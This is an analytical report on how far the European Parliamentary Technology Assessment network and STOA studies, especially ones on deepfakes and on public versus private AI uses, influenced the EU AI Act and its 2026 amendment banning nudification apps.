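# The influence of the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network on AI legislation and the EU AI Act

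## The network, the AI Act and what counts as influence

The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA) network is an association of offices, most of them in Europe, that advise parliaments on science and technology. One member is the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA), a group of members of parliament that commissions studies. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a regulation, in force since August 2024, that sets common rules for AI systems across the EU. EPTA's members published on AI while the EU was writing the Act, which raises the question of whether their work changed the law.

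### Technology assessment and the EPTA network

Technology assessment (TA) is the study of a technology's likely effects on society to inform public decisions. The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) traces the first formal definition to Joe Coates, who in 1976 emphasised unintended, indirect or delayed effects. A TA study on hiring software, for instance, would cover not only how well the software ranks candidates but also whom it wrongly screens out and what measures are open to legislators. These measures are called policy options, and a study can set them out without recommending any.

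Politicians created parliamentary technology assessment. The US Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and Grunwald (2026), in *Science Advice to Parliaments*, gives two reasons. The public had become aware that technical progress did damage as well as good, and Congress was worried about the separation of powers. The president and the departments had money, staff and full access to scientific knowledge, and their lead over the legislature was growing. In France, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, debates in the early 1980s on nuclear power, space and cable networks similarly convinced members of parliament that they could not assess the government's decisions. In 1983 they voted unanimously for an office of their own. Parliaments already had plenty of outside advice, but much of it came from interested parties. Bütschi and Almeida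 (2016), in *Technology Assessment for Parliaments*, stress the need for expertise free from lobbyists' influence.

The European offices formed EPTA in 1990, under the patronage of Enrique Barón Crespo, then President of the European Parliament. EPTA's *Organisational rules* require a full member to operate in Europe, serve a parliament, have its own budget and secretariat, and do technology assessment or similar work. Associate members take part in all activities but have no vote in the EPTA Council, the steering committee. The presidency changes every year, and EPTA (2026) reports that Greece handed it to Luxembourg at the Athens conference in November.

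Sources differ on how many members EPTA has. Its 2026 country list has 14 full members and 10 associates, among them Chile, Japan, South Korea and the United States. EPTA's home page gave a total of 23 in November 2026, while Grunwald counts 13 full members and 12 associates. EPTA's rules page lists 12 full members and 11 associates, and still includes the upper house of Russia's parliament. The country list is the best guide because it names every member, including Spain and Luxembourg, which the rules page omits.

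The network itself does little beyond holding an annual conference, keeping a shared database of projects and publishing joint reports, including one on AI and democracy in 2024. According to the project description for EPTA's *Sustainable Urban Mobility*, members contribute to a joint report by answering a common set of questions about their own countries, and a synthesis of the answers goes to the members of parliament at the conference. Twenty members contributed to the energy report that EPTA (2025) released in Paris. The offices that take part in a joint project are responsible for it. Advice to a particular parliament comes from that parliament's own office, so any influence "the network" has on a law is mostly the influence of individual offices.

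### Three ways to organise an office

The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis in Karlsruhe has run the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) since 1990, under a contract that the Bundestag puts out to tender every five years. Grunwald, who heads TAB, describes a strict division of labour in which politicians choose the topics and researchers then work on them independently. About every 18 months the committees and parliamentary groups send in 40 to 50 requests, of which TAB can take on around 12. The research committee must select these by consensus, so that the governing majority cannot block topics that the opposition wants. When the committee approves a finished report, it confirms only that TAB has done what it was hired to do, and politicians debate the content afterwards.

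In France, by contrast, senators and members of the National Assembly lead the Parliamentary Office for the Evaluation of Scientific and Technological Options (OPECST). Bütschi and Almeida note that these politicians carry out the assessments themselves, with support from staff. They also present the results. TAB's *EPTA Directors' Meeting in Angers, France* records that three OPECST members spoke at the meeting about their studies on nuclear energy, research integrity and plastic pollution.

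The Dutch Rathenau Instituut operates independently of politics. The education ministry founded it in 1986, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences governs it, and a ministerial decree guarantees its autonomy. Its task includes contributing to public debate as well as informing politicians.

These arrangements affect what evidence of influence researchers can find. A French legislator who has written an OPECST report may later vote on a bill about the same subject. This links advice closely to law, but it is hard to tell whether the report shaped the legislator's view or merely recorded it. TAB's work is easier to trace because it involves a request, a report and a formal handover to a committee. The Rathenau Instituut has more freedom, but no one in parliament is guaranteed to read its work.

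### STOA and the Parliament's other research services

STOA combines features of the French and German offices. It began in March 1987 as an 18-month pilot project, and the European Parliament made it permanent in 1988 on condition that it serve all standing committees. As at OPECST, politicians are in charge. A panel of 27 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) chooses what to study from proposals by committees and individual MEPs, and EPTA's comparative table describes the panel as sovereign in the final choice. As at TAB, others do the research. According to the European Parliament, a small unit of officials carries out the panel's decisions, mostly with outside help.

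The Parliament has several other sources of research, and it is easy to credit STOA with their studies. The European Parliament's *Policy departments and other sources of expertise available to committees* sets out who does what:

- **Policy departments** work at the request of committees. They write briefings and studies themselves and commission others from external experts. Separate departments serve the two committees that led the work on the AI Act.
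- **The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS)** contains units that assess planned legislation and evaluate existing law. Its Members' Research Service also follows bills and writes short briefings on them.
- **STOA's unit** sits inside EPRS, in the directorate for impact assessment and foresight, but takes its direction from the STOA panel.

An EPRS label therefore does not show whether the STOA panel commissioned a paper, and neither does the phrase "a study for the European Parliament", which could refer to work from any of these services. The distinction matters because when a policy department writes a study for a lead committee, its client has power over the legislative text. A STOA study may have begun with a committee's request or a single MEP's interest.

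### The AI Act from proposal to amendment

The European Commission, which alone drafts most EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few practices, set strict requirements for high-risk systems, imposed only transparency duties on limited-risk systems, and applied few rules or none to the rest. Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, then each adopted a position and negotiated a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. The dates below come mainly from the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, a page on the law's progress through the EU institutions.

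| Date | Step | Where advice could enter |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission publishes its proposal | Earlier, while Commission officials were drafting |
| December 2022 | Council adopts its common position | Through national governments and the parliaments that oversee them |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position, 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions | In the two years of committee drafts and amendments before the vote |
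| June to December 2023 | Trilogues, ending in a political agreement on 9 December | Through the negotiators and their staff |
| March 2024 | Parliament passes the Act, 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions | Hardly at all, since the deal was done |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | In guidelines and implementing rules |
| July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus, which amends parts of the Act, enters into force | While the institutions were preparing the amendment |

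STOA had its best opportunity to influence the Act at the committee stage. The committees for the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO) and for civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE) shared the file. Each had a rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's position. IMCO's was Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and LIBE's was Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group. Parliament changed the proposal considerably at this stage. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the position of June 2023, lists new bans on predictive policing and on scraping facial images from the internet, additions to the high-risk list, duties for general-purpose AI such as the models behind ChatGPT, and a European AI Office.

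National parliaments do not vote on EU regulations, but a report from TAB or the Rathenau Instituut could still influence the AI Act through a government's position in the Council or through an MEP who read it.

Dates also rule out some claims of influence. A 2022 study cannot be the source of a measure that was already in the Commission's proposal, though it may have helped to keep that measure in the text. A paper from autumn 2023 came too late to affect Parliament's position and could have influenced only the trilogues.

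### What counts as influence

A report can be available to every legislator without any of them opening it. Documented use means there is a record that legislators requested, discussed or cited the report. Influence means that a law or decision would have been different, or would not have been made, without the report. No single document can establish influence, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise.

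The best-known attempt to sort the effects of technology assessment is a project called TAMI. ITAS's *Technology Assessment in Europe. Between Method and Impact (TAMI)* dates it to 2002 and 2003 and gives the European Commission as its funder. In the project's book the Europäische Akademie (2004), the German institute that coordinated the work, defines impact as any change in what the people involved in a debate on technology know, think or do. The three kinds of effect are easiest to see in an invented case, a TA office's study of AI software that screens job applicants:

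- **Knowledge.** Members of a labour committee learn from the study that software trained on past hiring decisions can repeat old discrimination. They vote as they would have done anyway.
- **Opinions.** A member who had favoured a voluntary code for employers reads the study and comes round to binding rules. The bill stays as it was.
- **Actions.** The committee adds a duty to test such software for bias before use. No one had proposed this before the study appeared, and the duty ends up in the law.

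Only the last of these would be influence on legislation, and only if the committee would not have thought of the duty itself. TAMI combines the three kinds of effect with three aspects of an issue (scientific, social and political), which gives nine types of impact. These are divided into 21 specific roles, one of which is new legislation. The typology does not specify when an impact occurs, and a legislator's opinion may shift while the office and the committee are still discussing what to study.

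This scheme is useful for distinguishing effects, but it defines impact so broadly that an office can claim it whenever a politician has learned something. The people who drew it up worked in technology assessment, and STOA, the British parliamentary office and the Swiss TA centre were among the partners. They based it on their own experience and existing case studies, without collecting new data on effects. The Europäische Akademie is much more modest about legislation. It holds that a TA project should not make a new law its goal, because that outcome is beyond an office's control.

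### Why proof is hard

Laws seldom cite the studies behind them. The AI Act's definition of an AI system is a partial exception because its origin is unusually clear. According to Parliament's own account, MEPs changed the definition to match the one agreed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

Legislators also hear the same advice from many sources. The Europäische Akademie calls a single TA project "only one voice in a concert" of advice, and finds it almost impossible to trace a political outcome to one study. This is partly because TA studies rarely contain wholly new ideas, since their purpose is to give a full and balanced picture of existing arguments. The better an office does this, the more its report will overlap with what campaigners, companies and academics have been saying. TA offices have many such competitors, and the Europäische Akademie cites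 an estimate of about 10,000 people lobbying in Brussels at the time.

Citations are limited evidence of a TA report's influence. Bütschi and Almeida point out that politicians may pick from a report whatever supports a position they already hold, so a report can be cited in a debate without having changed anyone's mind. Influence may also leave no trace in the record. The few interview studies that the Europäische Akademie reviewed found that policymakers seldom use TA results as a direct guide to action. More often, the results change how they see a problem. Grunwald likewise considers most of TAB's impact indirect.

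One of Grunwald's own examples shows how hard it is to establish influence. TAB studied the effects of switching between winter and summer time, and German Christian Democrats passed the study to the European Parliament through their European party. Grunwald writes that this led to the Parliament's 2019 decision to abolish summer time, subject to agreement among the member states. But the Commission had already proposed ending the clock changes in 2018, after a public consultation that drew millions of replies. The study may well have helped, but the sequence of events alone is not enough to separate its effect from that of the consultation.

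A stronger case for influence would need to show that the report predates the change and that earlier drafts lacked the measure. It would help if the measure were unusual enough that other advisers were unlikely to have suggested it, or if the law repeated distinctive wording from the report. The best evidence would be testimony from the person who wrote the amendment, preferably someone with no stake in the TA office's reputation.

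## The European Parliament's record of requests and citations

In January 2015, six years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs set up a working group on robotics and AI. Its main task was to draft civil law rules, which determine among other things who pays when a machine causes damage. Mady Delvaux, an MEP from Luxembourg, chaired the group and became rapporteur for the resolution that followed. *How will robots change our lives?* (van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos, 2016) reports that the committee asked STOA for evidence to inform the group, and that STOA launched a study in response. The request gives some initial support to a claim of influence, because the committee had a text to write.

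### The 2016 study and the robotics resolution

The study *Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems* looked ahead to 2050. Cyber-physical systems, such as self-driving cars and care robots, combine networked computers, robots and AI, and act on the physical world. Experts first wrote briefing papers on seven areas of use, one of which was *CPS for community security and safety* (Henshaw and van Barneveld, 2016). Technical experts and social scientists then built scenarios to bring out possible public concerns. Finally, in what STOA calls "legal backcasting", the team worked back from those concerns to the existing laws that legislators might need to change. According to the project's abstract, not all effects of the technology translate easily into legislation, because people often disagree about whether an effect is harmful and who should answer for it.

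The dates limit the influence the published study could have had. *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (Delvaux, 2016) is dated 31 May 2016, and STOA announced its study on 30 June. The draft had already proposed a register of advanced robots, an EU agency for robotics and AI, compulsory insurance, and a possible legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated machines.

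STOA's staff could still have contributed before publication. Three paragraphs of the draft, all on ethical principles, are nearly identical to passages in the study's legal chapter, but the wording alone doesn't show who copied from whom. One of these paragraphs proposes a Charter on Robotics, which the draft sets out in full in an annex. The Charter consists of a voluntary code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model "licences" for designers and users. Under the Charter, designers should, for instance, build in kill switches, make a robot's decisions traceable and make sure people can recognise a robot as a robot.

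Parliament adopted the resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), on 16 February 2017. It lists the STOA study among its sources, and one of its recitals (the paragraphs that give the reasons for a resolution or law) credits STOA's unit with helping to draw up the Charter. This goes further than a citation because it attributes a specific part of the text to STOA. If the credit is accurate, most of the help must have come while the working group was still preparing the draft, since the Charter was almost complete by May. STOA's officials would then have influenced the resolution directly, and the published report would have mattered much less.

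Such credits warrant caution. The adopted Charter also mentions consultation with a European research project on robotics and neuroscience, but the draft contained the same passage without mentioning any project, so the acknowledgement was added after the passage was written.

STOA was credited even later. In October 2016 members of the Legal Affairs Committee tabled their amendments to the draft. The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), which contains the first 132, has four changes to the draft's list of sources, none of which adds the STOA study. *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017), the version the committee sent to the full Parliament on 27 January, contains neither the citation nor the recital about the Charter. Both were therefore added in the last three weeks, when the rest of the text was largely settled. Neither version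 identifies the member responsible. The citation shows that Parliament knew of the study and chose to acknowledge it, but it is poor evidence that MEPs used the study while drafting.

### The study's wording in the environment committee's opinion

Better evidence of the published study's influence comes from passages that do not mention it. When one committee leads on a file, others can send it opinions with suggested wording. Van Woensel and colleagues recommended the study as a tool for committees preparing opinions on Delvaux's draft, and listed eight committees that might find the accompanying policy briefing useful. The Committee on the Environment, Public Health and Food Safety was not on the list, but its opinion of October 2016 follows the study closely.

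The definition of cyber-physical systems is the easiest match to check. STOA described them as "technical systems of networked computers, robots and artificial intelligence" and added that they interact with their physical surroundings. The environment committee's definition is identical except that it has "network" instead of "networked". The committee did not name STOA as the source.

Several of the committee's suggestions then passed into the resolution. The table compares the origins of five passages.

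| Passage in the 2017 resolution | In the draft of May 2016? | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Charter on Robotics | Yes, almost as adopted | Delvaux's draft; Parliament later credited STOA's unit with helping |
| Europe's ageing population | No | Environment committee's opinion |
| Medical robots could cut health costs by freeing staff for prevention | No | Environment committee's opinion, joined to a passage from the industry committee |
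| Robotics should use less energy and produce less electronic waste | No | Environment committee's opinion |
| Machine learning brings benefits but makes it harder to ensure non-discrimination | No | Amendment by Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg |

The passages on ageing, medical robots and the environment echo the study's wording. This suggests that the wording passed from the study to the committee's opinion in October, then to the Legal Affairs Committee's report in January and the resolution in February. The dates are consistent with that sequence, and the shared definition makes coincidence unlikely.

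The term "cyber-physical systems" took a similar path. Delvaux's draft resolution did not use it, but the adopted text asks the Commission for a common EU definition of it. The term probably also reached the resolution through the civil liberties committee. *58 Amendments of Ádám KÓSA related to 2015/2103(INL)*, from Parltrack's database of the Parliament's records, includes an amendment that defines the systems much as STOA did. The committee's final opinion kept the term but dropped Kósa's definition. This is weaker evidence than the environment committee's near-verbatim definition, because engineers had been using the term for years.

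Without the STOA study, the resolution would probably have been worded differently but asked for much the same things. The draft had no section on environmental effects, and an environment committee would probably have asked for one whether or not STOA had written about the subject. Most of the passages borrowed from the study are observations about technology, though one leads to a request that the Commission apply the principles of a circular economy to any EU policy on robotics. The study supplied information and ready-made sentences, but it was hardly needed to win over opponents, since the committee adopted its opinion by 61 votes to none.

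The changes with the most legal weight came from other sources. Delvaux's draft made strict liability the general rule, so an injured person would have to prove the damage and its cause but not anyone's fault. The resolution leaves the choice between strict liability and a "risk management approach" to a later Commission evaluation. Three MEPs had tabled an amendment along these lines, in which they warned that a liability framework might be premature and attributed that view to robotics researchers and innovators. Parliament also dropped the draft's call for member states to consider a general basic income and a duty on companies to disclose how many smart robots they used.

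The Parliament also took advice on the file from sources other than STOA. According to Delvaux's explanatory statement, the working group consulted experts from very diverse backgrounds and included important contributions from them in the resolution. The Legal Affairs Committee, which led on the file, also commissioned a study from one of the Parliament's policy departments. The study discussed the draft directly and described the Charter as moving in the right direction, but the resolution does not cite it. Counting citations would therefore credit STOA but overlook the policy department's work.

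In its 2017 resolution, Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on civil law rules for robotics, but the resolution changed no law and the Commission was free to decline. At STOA, van Woensel and colleagues had expected the report to serve as a basis for future EU legislation if Parliament adopted it. One rule in the Charter resembles a duty in the AI Act. Under the Charter, designers should make robots identifiable as robots, and under the Act, providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. But the idea is fairly obvious, and ethicists and campaigners also argued for it in the years between the two texts.

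### The 2020 resolution on AI ethics

Parliament's next major request led more directly to the AI Act. On 20 October 2020 MEPs adopted a resolution, by 559 votes to 44 with 88 abstentions, asking the Commission for a law on the ethics of AI, robotics and related technologies. The Commission proposed the AI Act six months later, and a recital of the final Act cites the resolution as Parliament's request to protect ethical principles.

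The European Parliamentary Research Service's *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020) covers the same subject as the resolution, but its contact address is for the service's European Added Value staff, not STOA. These staff assess what a measure would gain from action at EU level. The study is evidence that the research service was advising on AI ethics at the time, but it does not show whether anyone was reading STOA's work.

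A STOA study could have influenced the Act through this resolution only if the study changed what Parliament asked for and Parliament's request then changed what the Commission proposed. A STOA citation in the resolution would document use of the study, but it would not establish that the study changed Parliament's request. MEPs can add a citation after a text is nearly finished, as the robotics file shows.

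The recital confirms that Parliament asked for the protection of ethical principles and that the negotiators wished to acknowledge this, but it does not connect any particular article of the Act to the resolution. The Commission had also raised the subject before Parliament did, in a white paper on regulating high-risk AI published in February 2020, eight months before the vote.

A convincing case for influence would trace one specific measure, absent from the white paper, from a STOA study to the resolution and then to the Commission's proposal. General principles such as transparency, human oversight and non-discrimination are too common to trace this way.

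### STOA and the people who wrote the Act

Once the proposal reached Parliament, STOA had a direct link to the drafting through Susana Solís Pérez, a Spanish MEP and STOA panel member who drafted the environment committee's opinion on the AI Act. In the robotics file, the study's wording had reached the resolution through that committee's opinion. Solís Pérez could have used STOA's work on AI in the same way, but her panel membership does not prove that she did. An MEP who drafts an opinion also hears from colleagues, assistants, companies and campaigners, and the two lead committees could ignore the environment committee's suggestions.

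The link to the two co-rapporteurs is weaker. Neither Brando Benifei nor Dragoş Tudorache appears on STOA's list of members for 2021. They could still have read its studies, and at least Benifei had earlier experience of the subject. Delvaux's report lists him among the members present in November 2016, when the employment committee voted on its opinion on the robotics draft. He therefore probably knew of the robotics file, but he may not have known of STOA's part in it.

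STOA's advisory board discussed the Commission's proposal in June 2021, two months after it came out, which left ample time for advice to reach the committees. The meeting is evidence that STOA was paying attention to the Act, but legislators can be said to have used the board's views only if those views reappear in a committee document or in an MEP's account of the drafting.

STOA has made stronger claims for itself. It described its work in 2021 as a "substantial contribution", and in 2024 it wrote of "feeding the discussions". Both phrases describe taking part in a debate, and neither identifies an amendment or provision that STOA changed. By 2024, the negotiators had already settled the Act's contents.

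In 2014 STOA surveyed its 15 panel members and some staff. Panel members are well placed to judge whether a study was clear or arrived on time, but less suited to judging its effect on legislation, because they choose the topics and have an interest in the panel's reputation. The survey also left out the MEPs who matter most for assessing influence, those outside the panel who draft and amend laws on the subjects it studies. It took place seven years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so its results could not be evidence about that law.

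## Two STOA studies compared with the adopted AI Act

While Parliament was preparing its position on the AI Act, STOA published two studies that commented on the Commission's draft. One, from July 2021, covered deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. The other, from May 2022, compared the draft's rules for public authorities with those for companies. Both made suggestions specific enough to check against the adopted law.

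The comparison below follows each suggestion through four texts: the Commission's proposal of April 2021, the Council's position of December 2022, Parliament's position of June 2023 and the final Act of 2024. It includes the suggestions that legislators ignored, because listing only the successes would make almost any study look influential.

A match between a study's suggestion and the Act does not show that legislators acted because of the study, even when the study came first. Other influences may also explain the match. In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for several stricter bans in a joint opinion. Campaign groups pressed for similar changes, and governments in the Council had their own ideas. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 then changed what legislators thought the law had to cover.

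### The deepfake study

*Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021) is the closest thing to a contribution by the EPTA network to the Act. Most of its authors worked at the Rathenau Instituut, an EPTA member, or at the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB. Van Huijstee, van Boheemen and colleagues reviewed research and existing law, interviewed nine experts and had others check their policy options. They grouped the options by the stages of a deepfake's life, from the technology and the person who uses it to the victim and the audience. Many options concerned other laws, such as the rules for online platforms, but eight fell within the draft Act.

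The draft required people who used AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it was fake. It placed no such duty on the tools' providers and did not class the tools as high-risk.

| Option | Final Act of 2024 | Where the change first appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Make providers build in labelling | Yes: providers must mark AI output in a machine-readable way | Parliament, June 2023, in a different form |
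| Specify how to label deepfakes | Partly: labels must be clear and appear by the first exposure | Council, December 2022 |
| Narrow the exceptions to labelling | Partly: art and satire need a lighter notice, but police remain exempt | Council, December 2022, and Parliament, June 2023 |
| Clarify whether the bans on manipulation cover deepfakes | No | Commission guidelines, February 2025 |
| Class deepfake tools as high-risk | No, except for tools meant to influence elections | Parliament, June 2023 (elections only) |
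| Ban certain uses, such as non-consensual pornography | No | Council and Parliament, March 2026 |
| Ban deepfakes in political advertising | No | None |
| Limit the spread of detection tools | No | None |

By 2024, legislators had adopted one of the eight options in full and two in part. Some matches were likely regardless of what MEPs read, because van Huijstee and colleagues presented every option they had found without favouring any. They called the last option, keeping the best detection tools secret, controversial. Secrecy would stop makers of deepfakes from adapting to the tools, but it could also leave everyone except the police unable to spot a fake.

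MEPs may also have read only the four-page summary, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021), which differs from the study on one point. Van Huijstee and colleagues concluded that some deepfakes, such as those capable of inciting violence, would meet the draft's conditions for a ban. In the summary, the same examples appear to meet the criteria for high-risk systems, which are legal.

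### Labelling and high-risk status

The strongest match between the studies and the Act is the duty on providers. Van Huijstee and colleagues noted that the draft left labelling entirely to the person making the deepfake, and that malicious users could not be expected to comply. One option they set out was to oblige providers to build labelling features into their tools. *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations* (Zolynski, 2026) explains that Article 50(2) of the final Act requires providers to design their systems to mark output as artificial in a machine-detectable format, for example with a watermark. The deployer, the party that uses the system, must still add the visible label.

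The spread of ChatGPT explains the timing of this change better than the study does, which came much earlier. The Council's position of December 2022, adopted 17 months after the study, still did not require providers to mark AI-generated content. Six months later, with ChatGPT in wide use, Parliament wanted generative systems to disclose that their content was AI-generated and to help people tell deepfakes from real images. The final duty covers text as well as images, audio and video, which suggests that legislators were thinking of chatbots as much as deepfakes. The idea was also not unique to STOA, as Van Huijstee and colleagues credited earlier literature and experts with suggesting watermarks and records of a file's origin. The study may have made the idea more familiar to MEPs, but legislators would probably have adopted a similar duty without it.

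The exceptions match more closely in substance. The draft exempted deepfakes used in law enforcement, the arts and the sciences, or wherever freedom of expression required it. Van Huijstee and colleagues feared that many deepfakes would go unlabelled as a result, and asked whether a satirical video would lose value if viewers knew it was fake. Similarly, the final Act requires the maker of an evidently artistic or satirical work to disclose the deepfake, but in a way that does not spoil the work. Negotiators could easily have reached such an obvious compromise between disclosure and artistic freedom on their own. Zolynski points out that the exception extends to any "analogous" work, which may let in more content than intended.

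Legislators did not class all deepfake tools as high-risk, although Van Huijstee and colleagues thought the case for doing so was easy to make because deepfakes can threaten fundamental rights. High-risk status would have required providers to assess risks, keep documentation, arrange human oversight and use good-quality data. The Act generally regulates uses rather than techniques, and Zolynski notes that deepfakes also have legitimate uses in education and art. She classes deepfakes used to influence elections as high-risk, which follows from an entry that Parliament added to the list of high-risk uses in 2023.

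### The ban on "nudification" apps

Nudification apps use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. Van Huijstee and colleagues had suggested banning certain uses of deepfakes, such as non-consensual pornography and political disinformation. The 2024 Act banned neither. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines that mentioned non-consensual intimate images as something the Act's existing bans might cover, but Zolynski doubted that such images would meet all the conditions.

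The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the Act, added an explicit ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Companies that break the rule risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban covers systems sold to generate such material and those sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

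Little in the ban's history suggests a link to the study. The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 did not contain the ban. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an analysis by the law firm Cuatrecasas, credits the Council with introducing it in its negotiating mandate of March 2026, while Parliament included an equivalent in its own position. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP and a rapporteur on the Omnibus. The two accounts are compatible, since the institutions settled their positions within two weeks of each other.

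The Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) opens with a note to national ambassadors that describes the talks up to 17 April. The note reports that both sides wanted a narrow ban that would not catch harmless systems, and it does not mention the STOA study. Such notes rarely credit research, so the omission is only weak evidence that the study had no influence.

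The gap of almost five years makes it less likely that the study led to the ban. A more likely trigger is the outcry in January 2026 after users prompted Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. Among campaign groups, AlgorithmWatch supported the ban in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) because existing EU law mainly dealt with the spread of such images on platforms, not with their creation. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators had rushed the ban through and bypassed the Act's own procedure for reviewing prohibitions. Such haste would be consistent with a reaction to the Grok scandal.

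In 2021, Van Huijstee and colleagues cited existing proposals for such bans in the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and their references for these include a 2020 manifesto by the Rathenau Instituut itself. They did not work out the details that define the 2026 ban, such as the standard of consent or the duty to take safety measures.

### The study of public and private duties

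The second study has a weaker connection to EPTA, because STOA commissioned it from TNO, a Dutch research organisation that is not an EPTA member. In *Regulatory divergences in the draft AI act*, Georgieva, Timan and Hoekstra (2022) examined manipulative AI, social scoring and biometric systems. For each, they set out the draft's rules for public and private users, then tested the distinction against real cases. They argued that the draft often treated similar systems differently depending on who used them, although the people affected faced much the same imbalance of power. The distinction was also hard to apply because companies build many of the systems that authorities use.

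The study's three formal options are broad. One is "co-regulation", for example, which is too general to trace in the adopted Act. The study's criticisms of particular provisions are easier to trace, and the table includes the main ones alongside the more specific options.

| Criticism or option | Final Act of 2024 | Where the change first appeared |
|---|---|---|
| The social scoring ban covers only public authorities | Changed: it covers everyone | Council draft, November 2021 |
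| The manipulation bans require intent | Changed: a distorting effect is enough | Council draft, November 2021 |
| The manipulation bans cover only physical or psychological harm | Changed: they cover any significant harm | Parliament, June 2023 |
| The ban on exploiting vulnerable people covers only age and disability | Partly: it adds social or economic situation, but not ethnicity or religion | Council draft, November 2021 |
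| Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation need only transparency | Partly: some uses are illegal and others high-risk | Parliament, June 2023 |
| Police tools for detecting deepfakes are high-risk, but deepfakes are not | Partly: police tools left the high-risk list | Council, December 2022 |
| People harmed by AI lack redress | Partly: they can complain and ask for explanations | Council, December 2022, and Parliament, June 2023 |
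| Risk assessments should fit with data protection law | Partly: one new assessment can build on an existing one | Parliament, June 2023 |
| Companies may use real-time biometric identification | Unchanged | Parliament, June 2023, but dropped in the trilogues |
| The ban on real-time identification leaves out online spaces | Unchanged, though the Act bans untargeted scraping of facial images | Parliament, June 2023 (scraping only) |
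| Police are exempt from some transparency duties | Unchanged | None |
| No one must assess AI's long-term effects on society | No such duty | None |

Eight of the 12 points match the final Act at least in part, compared with three of eight for the deepfake study. But three of the eight matching changes were in a Council draft months before Georgieva and colleagues published their analysis of the Commission's original wording.

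The timing is more consistent with STOA influence on the widening of "harm". Georgieva and colleagues objected that EU law usually leaves the type of harm open, and that proving individual harm is very difficult. Parliament switched to "significant harm" 13 months after the study came out, whereas the Council had kept the old wording. However, Georgieva and colleagues drew the point about proof from a 2021 commentary by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, which MEPs could have read directly.

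### Who changed the social scoring ban

Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or personal characteristics and treating them unfairly because of the score. The Commission's draft banned only public authorities, and others acting on their behalf, from doing this. Some private scoring, such as credit scoring, counted as high-risk but remained legal.

Georgieva and colleagues gave examples of what this left out. One Dutch insurer offered health insurance discounts to customers who let an app track their physical activity, and some lenders judged borrowers by data from their phones. Companies like these decide who gets essential services. The study found no clear reason to consider their scores less threatening than a government's.

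The data protection authorities had made much the same argument in a June 2021 opinion. They pointed out that private companies, such as social media and cloud providers, could also score people, and asked for a ban on all social scoring. Georgieva and colleagues do not list the opinion among their references.

The Council of the European Union was the first institution to extend the ban to private actors in the draft, in its *Presidency compromise text* (2021), dated 29 November. Slovenia, which then held the Council's presidency, had asked governments in October for written suggestions on the draft's first 29 articles, and 18 responded. Georgieva and colleagues finished their manuscript in March 2022 and published it in May.

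The presidency's summary of its changes does not explain this one or name the governments behind it. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* suggests that the Council may have been responding to commentators who thought the proposal too lenient towards companies. Holistic AI's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the Council's later text, gives a different reason, which is that authorities might otherwise have got round the ban by hiring private firms. That can be only part of the explanation, because the original draft already covered scoring on an authority's behalf, though Georgieva and colleagues found that wording unclear. The joint opinion is the clearest earlier request for the change, but that does not prove it persuaded the Council.

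Parliament followed in 2023. Its rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, circulated compromise amendments on 24 February that extended the ban to private entities, according to a Euractiv article republished by European Business Review. The study had been published nine months earlier and could have helped to persuade MEPs, but the Council's text had already included the change for more than a year. The final Article 5(1)(c) no longer mentions public authorities, and Recital 31 refers to scoring "by public or private actors". Both institutions supported the change before the trilogues began, so the study is very unlikely to have affected the outcome.

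### Biometric identification and deepfake detection

Real-time biometric identification compares the faces of people in a public place with a database as they pass. The draft AI Act banned it for law enforcement, with exceptions, but let companies use it under the high-risk rules. Georgieva and colleagues described a Dutch supermarket that scanned customers' faces to find known shoplifters, until the data protection authority issued a formal warning. They saw no good reason to hold the police to a stricter standard than a shop, especially as companies face fewer democratic checks.

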